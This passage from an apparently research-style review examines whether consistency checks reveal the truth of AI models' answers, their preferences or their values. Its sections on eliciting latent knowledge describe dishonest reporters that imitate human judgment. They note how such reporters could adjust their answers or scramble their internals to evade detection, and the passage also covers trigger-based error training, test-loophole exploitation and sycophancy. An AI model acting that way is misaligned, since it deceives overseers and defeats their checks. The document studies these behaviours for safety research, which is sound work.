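GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini in both columns, so coherence did not always increase with size. Confusion about which rung was better can't explain the failures, because models comparing two rungs of a ladder directly picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Randomness is also unlikely to explain them, since Ajayi and colleagues used the least random setting and most choices were nearly unanimous.

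The pass rates are still hard to interpret because one small dip fails a whole curve, while a flat curve passes. A model that always chose the comparison statement over the rung would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was nearly flat, and with reasoning it had the smallest share of curves with a clear upward trend (58%). Reasoning also made upward trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of their improvement may come from flatter curves.

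The two studies are more compatible than they seem. A rough ranking is enough to avoid most cycles among randomly chosen outcomes, which are often far apart in value, but it will often misorder neighbouring rungs, which are close together. A rung's position still helped predict the models' choices for about 95% of ladders. Current models therefore seem to have rough preferences that predict most of their choices, but not a utility function precise enough to rely on in close cases. Both studies combined the two orders, which may make the preferences look steadier than they are in a single conversation.

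### What a consistent set of choices leaves open

If a set of choices passes a consistency check, at least one objective fits them, but usually many do. Suppose an assistant prefers hotel A to B and B to C, where A is the cheapest and nearest to the client's office and C is the most expensive and furthest away. The assistant may be minimising cost or travel time, and to tell which, the examiner has to add a hotel that is cheap but distant. The objective may even have nothing to do with the outcomes. A model that always chose the alphabetically first option would have transitive preferences. Ladders can expose such a model because it would often prefer a worse rung to a better one.

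The objective may also fail to carry over to other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the models were urged to try harder, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The utilities may therefore predict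 what a model will choose without affecting how hard it works.

Consistency also does not make an objective acceptable. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model that always valued lives at this ratio would pass every test in this section.

### Objections to the axioms

Some reasonable attitudes fail these tests. Standard theory assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. But someone choosing between careers in law and music may be unable to rank them. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, but often it doesn't.

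The studies of utilities force models to choose, which hides such gaps. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and the share of the time they did so ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. Some of these answers may reflect habitual caution. But a model that can't compare a career in law with one in music might pick law when forced to choose, and later pick music over slightly better-paid law, without preferring either. The ladder test would count this as a failure, so some of the failures that Ajayi and colleagues found may be reasonable choices between options the models couldn't compare.

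Gaps in a system's preferences can still leave it worse off. An adviser that can't rank a law career against a music career might swap a better-paid law job for a music job, then swap the music job for a worse-paid law job. It can avoid this loss by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse. An examiner should therefore let models decline to rank two options, then check whether a series of their choices leaves them with something they rank below what they started with.

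Expected-utility theory adds axioms for choices under uncertainty, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out in its tests of language models. The theory requires a chooser to weigh outcomes by their probabilities, which rules out ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both choices, because preferring the first urn for red implies that this probability is below 50%, and preferring it for black implies that it is above 50%.

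Andrews notes that some people might want an AI system to be cautious in this way when it faces genuine uncertainty. Weaker axioms allow this caution. For example, a chooser might consider any share of red balls from 30% to 70% possible and judge each bet by its worst case. Each bet on the unknown urn has a 30% chance of winning in its worst case, so preferring the known urn is consistent. Economists have developed tests of these axioms that work on a limited number of choices. But weaker axioms also allow more patterns of choice, so passing such a test reveals less about how the system will choose next.

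## How a coherent system can be systematically wrong

### Coherent but false forecasts

Consistency checks compare a system's answers with one another, so they miss an error that shifts all the answers together. The simplest case is a forecaster who is certain of something false, such as Andrews and Sarkar's example of someone who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster gives 100% to every event that includes that outcome and 0% to every other event, and those probabilities are coherent whatever the examiner asks about.

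On the 14 questions about a stock's next daily return, this forecaster puts 100% on the highest of the four bins. Its answers are perfectly coherent, with an arbitrage profit of zero, but its expected Brier score is about 0.48 if returns follow a bell curve. A forecaster that answers 50% to all 14 questions is very incoherent, since the four bins alone add up to 200%. Its arbitrage profit is 0.25, worse than that of any of the 15 models in the study, but its Brier score is also 0.25, just over half that of the coherent forecaster.

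If the examiner uses only negation and paraphrase checks, a forecaster who always answers 50% passes, and so does one who correctly answers 20% for events that happen 20% of the time. But on those events the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.25, while the second's expected score is better, at 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16.

A forecaster with one mistaken belief is much harder to catch than one who always answers 50%, or always 0% or 100%. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that a shipping strait will close next month, but the forecaster puts it at 30%. The forecaster correctly believes that oil has an 80% chance of passing $120 a barrel if the strait closes and a 10% chance if it stays open. The right forecast for oil is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17%, but this forecaster arrives at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. All of the forecaster's answers come from a single probability distribution,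 so they satisfy all ten of Paleka and colleagues' relations. The error is systematic, so if asked about tankers or petrol prices, the forecaster will give more wrong answers that are consistent with the first ones.

The linear program can't catch such an error either. On the stock questions, it tests whether the other 11 answers follow from the probabilities of three bins, but it can't test whether those three probabilities are accurate.

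### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between answers is sometimes very good evidence that they are true. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two witnesses, each right 70% of the time, both assert it. If they are independent, both will do so with probability 0.7² = 0.49 if the claim is true and 0.3² = 0.09 if it is false. The probability that the claim is true is then

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84%.

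Two witnesses are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one said tells us nothing more about what the other will say. If the second witness repeats the first, the probability that the claim is true stays at 70%. If the second copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently, it rises to about 75%. The difference grows with the number of witnesses. If ten independent witnesses agree, the claim is 99.98% likely to be true, but if nine of them are repeating the first, it is still only 70% likely.

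Agreement between answers from one AI system adds little evidence that they are correct, because they come from the same training data and the same trained model and so share its biases. Asking again in a new session prevents the model from copying its earlier answer, but doesn't give it a new source of information.

Agreement among one system's answers still has some value, because it can rule out slips. Suppose a model's usual answer is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, but each time it is asked, it has a 10% chance of slipping and giving the opposite answer. A single answer is then right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. If ten wordings of a question all get the same answer, that is almost certainly the model's usual answer, which is right 70% of the time. More wordings can't raise the accuracy above 70%.

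Consistency predicted correctness better on Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems than on their statistics questions, perhaps because mistakes in arithmetic are often slips.

### Does coherence indicate truth?

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together, rather than by resting on secure foundations. They usually take coherence to require beliefs to support one another as well as be probabilistically coherent. For example, these beliefs make one another more likely: John was at the scene of a robbery, he owns the same type of gun as the robber, and he deposited a large sum the next day.

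The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two long-standing objections to the view that coherence justifies beliefs. A set of beliefs may fit together perfectly without any input from the world, and for any coherent set there may be another that is just as coherent but contradicts it. The forecasters who put the chance of the strait closing at 10% and 30% illustrate the second objection.

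C. I. Lewis defended coherence in 1946 by arguing that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because a false witness could have told many other stories. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (Roche, 2010) gives the example of a crime with ten equally likely suspects, including Smith. Suppose each witness names the culprit 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, he is 70% likely to be guilty, and a second independent witness who names him raises this to 98%. The increase is larger than it would be with yes-or-no reports because two mistaken witnesses will rarely pick the same innocent person.

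Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement could make a story credible even if no single report had any credibility of its own. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved that this is impossible on the usual definitions, extending an earlier argument by Michael Huemer. A witness who picks a name at random is equally likely to name Smith whether Smith is guilty or innocent. Neither that report nor any number of independent reports like it changes the probability that Smith is guilty.

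Roche replies that BonJour meant only reports that are as likely to be false as true. In the example with ten suspects, if two independent witnesses who are each right half the time both name Smith, he is 90% likely to be guilty. The arithmetic is right, but a single such report already raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%, which is strong evidence. Lewis's more modest view that agreement can strengthen existing credibility but can't create it therefore looks correct. BonJour later moved away from coherentism.

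Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of reports need not be more likely to be true, even when each report has some credibility, because adding a claim can make a story more coherent but can't make the whole story more probable. For example, "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together better once we add "Tweety is a penguin", but all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two alone. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied that this overlooks the evidence for the added claim. If a third person reports that Tweety is a penguin, that report also supports the first two claims, and the larger set can be more probable than the smaller set was before that report. This reply depends on having a third report. If a model invents a detail to make its story fit together, the detail adds no evidence, and Klein and Warfield's argument still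 applies.

Two later results are more damaging to the case for coherence. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) showed that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true. This holds even under assumptions that favour coherence, namely that the reports are independent, each has some credibility, and the witnesses in the two sets being compared are equally reliable. Olsson's result does not cover trivial measures that give the same score to every case of agreement between two witnesses.

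An invented example shows how Bovens and Hartmann's proof works. Three witnesses each make a different claim, and the three claims form either set A or set B. Before anyone speaks, each set has a 10% chance of being entirely true. Set A has a 90% chance of containing exactly two false claims. Set B has a 20% chance of containing exactly one false claim and a 70% chance of containing three. A witness with 90% reliability asserts a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. The table gives the probability that all three claims are true after all three witnesses assert them.

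| Reliability of each witness | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 60% | 20% | 23% |

Highly reliable witnesses might back one false claim but will rarely back two, so set A is safer. With less reliable witnesses, the more likely danger in set A is that two of them are wrong, and set B is slightly safer. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, it gives the wrong answer for one of these groups of witnesses.

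Olsson's proof concerns two witnesses who make the same claim. Suppose both name Smith, and each is either perfectly reliable or guessing at random. If each has a 50% chance of being reliable, Smith is 90% likely to be guilty when there were two suspects and 93% likely when there were ten. If each has only a 10% chance, the figures are 60% and 33%. Agreement on one name out of ten is more striking than agreement on one out of two, but the claim isn't always more likely to be true.

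Bovens and Hartmann's two sets start with the same probability, so their result avoids the objection that Smith was less likely to be guilty in the first place when there were ten suspects. Critics have proposed holding more things equal, but this risks making coherence indicate truth by definition. Huemer instead rejects the usual definition of independence. Olsson, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, replies that the standard definition has proved very useful elsewhere in philosophy and computer science.

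Coherence still has weaker links to truth. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set of claims was usually also the more probable, by almost every established measure of coherence. Coherence can also be evidence that the sources are reliable. If each witness has a 10% chance of being reliable, their agreement that Smith is guilty raises that chance to 11% when there are two suspects and 17% when there are ten. Using consistency to rank forecasting models by accuracy is similar. However, Stefan Schubert has proved that no measure of coherence indicates reliability in every case.

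For language models, the most doubtful assumption in these results is that the reports are independent. The results assume independence because it strengthens the case for coherence, so dropping the assumption doesn't rescue the idea that coherence guarantees truth. An examiner therefore can't turn a consistency score into a probability that the answers are true without also knowing how reliable the system is and how much its errors have in common, neither of which can be determined from the score alone.

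### Consistent mistakes in language models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and only then. An examiner might miss the problem if every question mentioned Bob, but would notice it after changing the name. Simple measurements of the models' internal activity usually still revealed the right answer, so the models had not lost the knowledge.

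Newer models make consistent mistakes without such training. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something with a given property, and then asked each model whether its own output had that property. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then solves it. In another, it lists the features of an example and then judges whether the example has them. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch, listed its features, and then denied that the line had all of them.

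Mancoridis and Hitzig compared these results with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed as genuine errors. They scored consistency on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they adjusted for the models' accuracy on an ordinary medical exam, a model that scored 0.2 higher on consistency had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This is the reverse of what researchers have mostly found in forecasting.

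The result is suggestive but not strong. Mancoridis and Hitzig report it as significant (p = 0.036), but a standard correction for having only ten models would leave it just short of significance. The association also became much weaker when they left out one of the 12 tests, which checks whether a model will endorse an answer it has supported with incomplete reasoning. Many of the medical mistakes are similar, since the model gives roughly the right advice but omits a safety warning or doesn't mention when a patient needs urgent care.

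Some of the consistency may also come from a tendency to answer yes. A model that approved everything it had written would do well on many of these tests, but it would also approve its own mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from a stable grasp of the concepts. Checks on forecasts are less vulnerable to it, because a model fails them if it gives high probabilities to both an event and its negation.

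The association holds between models, but when Mancoridis and Hitzig compared medical topics within a single model, its consistency on a topic did not predict how often it repeated mistakes there. A hospital that already uses one of these models therefore can't use the model's consistency to find the topics on which it is dangerous. The study still gives a good reason not to rely on a model to review its own work, because the review may repeat the mistake.

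### Answers that match what examiners would believe

A system may also be wrong because it gives the answers its examiners would believe, even when it has the information to give better ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan it considers. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. The AI's predictions account for the tampering, so in some sense it knows about the theft, but people watching the video would not.

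The owners therefore train a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. The reporter might become a direct translator, which translates what the AI has worked out about the diamond into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every case that people can judge correctly, but when the tampering is too clever for people to detect, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

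Simple consistency checks can't distinguish a model that reports what it knows from a human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would. If a careful person would give a 95% chance that the diamond is there, they would also give a 5% chance that it is not, and a good simulation reproduces both answers. The human simulator could fail a check if the people it imitates are incoherent, but a better simulation of more careful people would pass.

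Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing answers across situations. In two nearly identical cases, the tampering might be obvious to a human in one and invisible in the other. If the reporter mentions the tampering only where it is obvious, the examiner has reason to suspect that the reporter is imitating human judgment.

They also give a subtler example, in which a robber will take the diamond unless the AI stops him. Across all the plans, the AI has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems wrong. But suppose some plans include a harmless-looking step, such as repeatedly reading the same part of the computer's memory, that leads to tampering 49% of the time. People can see this step but don't know that it matters.

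When a plan includes the step, the diamond appears safe about half the time. A person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally good explanations, so the human simulator divides those cases between them. It gives each about a 25% chance but gives both together only 0.5%, whereas two unrelated events with those chances would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives a 49% chance of tampering, a 1% chance of a successful defence and a 0.5% chance of both, as expected if the two are unrelated. The human simulator's answers imply that each event makes the other less likely, and an examiner could penalise that pattern.

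But a dishonest reporter could learn to hide this pattern. Christiano and colleagues describe one that starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for combinations of events that will seem suspiciously related, and adjusts the answers to remove the pattern. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They admit that the argument is "very far from watertight", and think some check may give honest reporters a large advantage.

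Tests designed to detect a human simulator directly may also fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss proposals to detect one by checking whether the reporter is also useful for predicting human answers. A human simulator could be scrambled internally so that it does badly on those prediction tasks while still giving the answers people would believe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove more generally that no training method that gives feedback only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, developers train a weather reporter on temperature, rainfall and wind, which they can measure, and then ask it about sunshine, which they can't. The reporter may give its own best guess or the answer its evaluators would mark as true. The theorem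 doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely.

### Why honest answers might be easier to keep consistent

An honest system that reads every answer from a single coherent model of the world will give consistent answers without extra effort. A dishonest system has to make each false answer fit all the others an examiner might compare it with. Just 30 yes-or-no facts about the vault allow more than a billion possible situations. If the examiner picks the comparisons at random, preparing for only a few of them won't be enough, and Christiano and colleagues think honesty might then be the easiest way to pass.

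This advantage depends on how hard it is to translate the system's knowledge into human terms. Suppose the AI represents the vault as a vast number of atoms. It can answer honestly only by working out which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond on a pedestal, whereas pleasing its examiners requires only a model of how people think. The work that takes doesn't grow as the AI's own model becomes more detailed. For a sufficiently complicated AI, deception could therefore take less work than honesty, even including the work of keeping its answers consistent.

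The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes. Consistency checks might eventually make lying harder, but the forecaster who sincerely puts the chance of the strait closing at 30% can give coherent answers as easily as one who puts it at 10%.

Christiano and colleagues preferred the idea of examining why a reporter is consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the AI's model of the world is consistent, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. Knowing the reason would give an examiner much better evidence than the answers alone. But Christiano and colleagues could not say exactly what counts as a reason, and finding one would require looking inside the system.

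### The ideally coherent Caligula

Andrews points out that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and terrible values. Allan Gibbard introduced an extreme example of terrible values, the ideally coherent Caligula, which Sharon Street discusses in defending her own view of ethics. This imaginary emperor wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs about ordinary facts, his preferences never run in circles, and he would still endorse his aim after reflecting on it as carefully as anyone could, so he would pass every consistency check on his values.

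Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and most would say that Caligula is mistaken. His conclusions all follow from a bad starting point, like those of the forecaster with one false belief. If realists are right, an examiner needs evidence about morality besides coherence. Realists disagree about where that evidence comes from, and many rely on intuitions about particular cases, which Caligula doesn't share.

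Street is an anti-realist who thinks a person's reasons depend on what that person values. She accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula would make no mistake by his own standards and would have reason to torture people. But other people's reasons to stop him come from their own values, so his coherence doesn't weaken them. She also stresses how different he is from any real human, which makes the conclusion less disturbing in practice.

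Other anti-realists try to avoid that conclusion. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must, to be consistent, value their own humanity and therefore everyone else's. On her view, Caligula is incoherent, and a deep enough consistency check could reveal this. This is the most hopeful answer for an examiner, but many philosophers doubt that valuing one's own humanity commits one to valuing other people's. Gibbard holds that to call an act wrong is partly to express an attitude towards it, so people can condemn Caligula without finding any inconsistency in his values.

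Coherence is not enough, whichever side of this dispute is right. Realists think Caligula's values are false, and Street thinks everyone else has good reason to resist him, so neither would trust him with power. Street's reassurance that real people are unlike Caligula also applies less to an AI system, which doesn't share the biology and upbringing that give most people some concern for others. Training may give it similar values, but examiners would have to check what its values are as well as whether they are coherent.

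## Correcting or training a system with the checks

An examiner who finds contradictions in a system's answers can remove them by prompting, repairing the finished answers or training the system further. But a system can stop contradicting itself without learning anything about the world, and once developers optimise a system to pass a check, passing it becomes weaker evidence that the answers are right.

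### Prompting and repair

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tried a prompt aimed at negation on GPT-4. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 19 to 5 out of 175 question tuples (10.9% to 2.9%), but strong violations of the paraphrase check rose from 13 to 18 out of 104 (12.5% to 17.3%). The fall is too large to be chance. The rise could easily be chance, so the prompt may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped with anything except negation.

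Paleka and colleagues automated the repair of forecasts in a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which sits on top of an ordinary forecasting model. When a user asks about an event, the program takes four steps:

1. It writes one or more related questions, such as the negation.
2. It asks the underlying model each question separately.
3. It works out the consistent probabilities to which a trader would move the prices in the logarithmic market.
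4. It returns the new probability for the user's question and discards the others.

If the model gives 60% to a bill passing and 60% to its failing, the user gets 50%.

The program's answers can still conflict. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. A user who asks the original question gets about 55%, because the program reconciles its forecast with that of the first paraphrase. A user who asks the first paraphrase gets about 65%, because the program reconciles its forecast with that of the second. Negation causes less conflict, because negating "the bill will pass" gives "the bill will fail", and negating that returns the original question. Both users' answers then come from much the same pair of forecasts.

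Paleka and colleagues also stacked the program on top of itself, up to four layers deep. Each layer doubles the number of forecasts when the check involves two questions, so four layers need 16 forecasts for every answer. Because stacking requires so many forecasts, they tested only GPT-4o mini and only the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. The program became more consistent on whichever checks it used, especially negation, and extra layers increased that consistency further. It did not become reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

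The guaranteed gain from repairing a forecast doesn't apply here, because the program keeps only one of the repaired answers. Combining two forecasts should still cancel some slips, but the benefit is small. In Yuan and colleagues' test, slips accounted for about 0.023 of GPT-5.1's Brier score of 0.152. If the slips are independent, averaging each forecast with the one its negation implies would remove half of that 0.023 and lower the score to about 0.140. A small experiment could miss such a gain.

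*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author study that has not been peer reviewed, adjusted a small model's answers about 412 real-world statements to make them consistent. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% where the adjustment reconciled the model's answers to a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% where it made the answers to two versions of a question agree. The model was close to guessing in both cases, so its answers contained little knowledge for the adjustment to draw on.

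### Searching for truth inside a model

Consistency can also help to draw out what a model already represents. Burns and colleagues proposed a method for this, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The examiner writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while reading each version. The search then looks for a linear probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the version is true. It needs no answer key, because it picks the probe with the lowest average value of

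(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

The first term is the negation check. The second penalises a probe that answers 50% to everything, which would otherwise get a perfect score. Assigning 90% to a statement and 10% to its negation gives a penalty of 0.01, while assigning 50% to both gives 0.25. But 10% and 90% also give 0.01, so we can't tell from the score which end of the scale means "true".

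Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can perfectly optimize this score. Take any feature that splits the questions into two groups, such as whether they mention an animal. Let p_yes be 1 and p_no be 0 for questions that do, and the reverse for the rest. Both terms are then zero for every question, even though the probe detects only whether an animal is mentioned. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that the probe has found truth rather than some other prominent feature. The proof doesn't show that the search will usually find such a feature, since a linear probe can use only what is easy to read from the activations.

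### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to solve this problem with a further requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, labels a collection of claims as true or false so that the model can predict each label from the others. It looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions.

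Here yᵢ is the label on claim xᵢ, P is the probability the model assigns to that label given the other examples, and α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. The contradiction rules are simple. For example, two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right.

One of the paper's examples has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. One favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code. Neither fits a single idea of harmlessness, so the labels within each are hard to predict from one another. The remaining two labellings are exact opposites, and logic can't decide between them. The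 model prefers the one that favours honesty and correct code because it has already learned what "harmless" means.

With thousands of claims, there are too many possible labellings to try them all. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the others, and fixes any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape early mistakes, but it does this less often as the search goes on. Under the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept on the first step and about a 1% chance after 2,500 steps. The researchers then train the model on the labels the search produced.

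The table shows how accurate the results were on four tasks with known answers.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

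The supplied labels were correct answers on every task except the third, where individual human annotators provided them. The blog task most resembles judging a superhuman system, because people are bad at it. Five annotators gave perfectly consistent labels but were right only about 60% of the time.

Wen and colleagues then used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This version labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They used the labels to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's replies during training. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model judged the assistants, so this is weaker evidence than the results on tasks with answer keys.

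The method fails when nothing leads the model to the concept that the examiner wants. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model did no better than chance, even though a coherent set of labels existed.

Logical consistency also contributed less than the method's name suggests. Without the penalty for contradictions, results on misconceptions were only moderately worse, but on helpful and harmless replies the search almost always ended with the same label on every claim. Wen and colleagues credit most of the success to mutual predictability, and therefore to what the model had learned before the search began.

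Another test compared the method's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The method's labels led to better results, probably because their errors fitted the model's own understanding of the task. This helps accuracy, but it suggests that the remaining errors are systematic, and further consistency checks would tend to miss them.

### Training on agreement

A simpler way to train without an answer key is to ask a model each question many times, treat its most common answer as correct and train it to give that answer. Suppose there are ten questions. On six, the model is right 60% of the time. On the other four, it is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 60%.

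That improvement happens only once. The model now gives the same answer every time it gets the same question, so it can learn nothing more from agreement, and it gives four wrong answers with full confidence. A model that answered "7" to every question would earn the same reward, and training that rewards only agreement cannot prevent this.

Dragonevskiy saw a model with 1.5 billion parameters collapse into consistent but uninformative answers during training. The model learned facts while a simulated bettor looked for Dutch books against its answers, and the bettor's guaranteed profit counted as a penalty. The bettor could exploit a statement and its negation, or the same statement in two formats, such as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. Profits on negation pairs almost disappeared, but two of the four runs fell to chance on questions that required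 combining comparisons, such as working out that A is taller than C from the heights of A, B and C. Collapsed models either answered about 50% to everything or gave extreme answers that were consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth.

The remedy was to add a Brier penalty on statements with known answers. The table compares the versions, with lower profits meaning fewer contradictions.

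| Training | Profit on negations (median) | Profit across formats (mean) | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 | – |
| Facts, Brier penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

Learning facts made this model much more accurate but no more consistent. The Brier penalty helped with negations, which it scored directly, but only the bettor reduced differences between formats. With all three parts, eight of ten runs passed Dragonevskiy's test for stability.

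Dragonevskiy also gives a reason to expect that ordinary training won't remove differences between formats. Suppose half of a model's training texts assert a claim and half deny it, and 80% of those that assert it are formal but only 20% of those that deny it are. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% in a formal context and 20% in an informal one. Someone who sells it a ticket on the claim at 80 cents and buys one back at 20 makes 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind won't change these prices, because they correctly predict the texts. The difference in price is a fault only when a user's choice of style has no bearing on whether the claim is true, and training that scores one text at a time includes no rule that style is irrelevant to truth.

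These are small models, and the method was less stable at 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed. Four further runs with adjusted settings remained stable, which is encouraging but not much evidence.

### Bad habits can become consistent too

Training for consistency can make a model's faults more regular. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, started with 108 models deliberately given a fault. Some exploited loopholes in their tasks, for instance by writing code designed only to pass the tests. Others agreed with users who were wrong, confirming for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. The researchers then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself.

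Loophole-seeking usually became less common, and with two of the methods it fell in 80% of runs. But models usually became more likely to agree with mistaken users. This tendency fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Two of the seven methods train a model to respond to a prompt containing a user's opinion as it would to a neutral one, and even they increased the tendency more often than they reduced it.

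Some methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this increases a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and reduces the fault if they are less likely to have it. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its answers and the method picks the most confident of three. If flattering answers are always more confident than honest ones, the method picks a flattering answer unless all three are honest, so 94% of the training examples will be flattering. If flattering answers are always less confident, the method picks one only when all three are flattering, so only 22% will be.

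Selection can't explain all of the results, because training a model on its own answers without choosing among them accounted for much of the reduction in the less stable faults. The models' faults were also artificial, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary assistants. The study is still good evidence that developers can't assume more consistency means better behaviour.

### The case for training on consistency

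Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should train for consistency anyway. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that are visible only when answers are compared. If a model praises an essay when the user claims to have written it and criticises the same essay otherwise, each review may look reasonable by itself. They also think it is often easier to recognise that two answers conflict than to write a good answer, so a model can do much of the judging.

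They list several ways to combine consistency with ordinary training. The simplest is to maximise

performance on individual answers + λ × consistency between related answers,

where λ sets how much consistency matters. The performance term is there to rule out trivial solutions. A model trained only for consistency might learn to be so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They also suggest keeping the model close to its earlier version, so that it doesn't drift too far in search of agreement.

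In a related experiment, *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) taught a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then asked it to state the biases. The model was rewarded when a stated bias fitted the flips the model produced. For ten coins left out of this training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 means the stated biases match perfectly and 0 means they are no better than stating the average every time. A model told the true biases of all the other coins reached 0.62.

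The same approach made a model's description of its own rules more useful. A second model read the rules and predicted which requests the first would refuse, and its accuracy rose from 36% to 92%. When the researchers instead trained the first model's behaviour to fit the rules, its failure rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, with no large increase in refusals of harmless ones.

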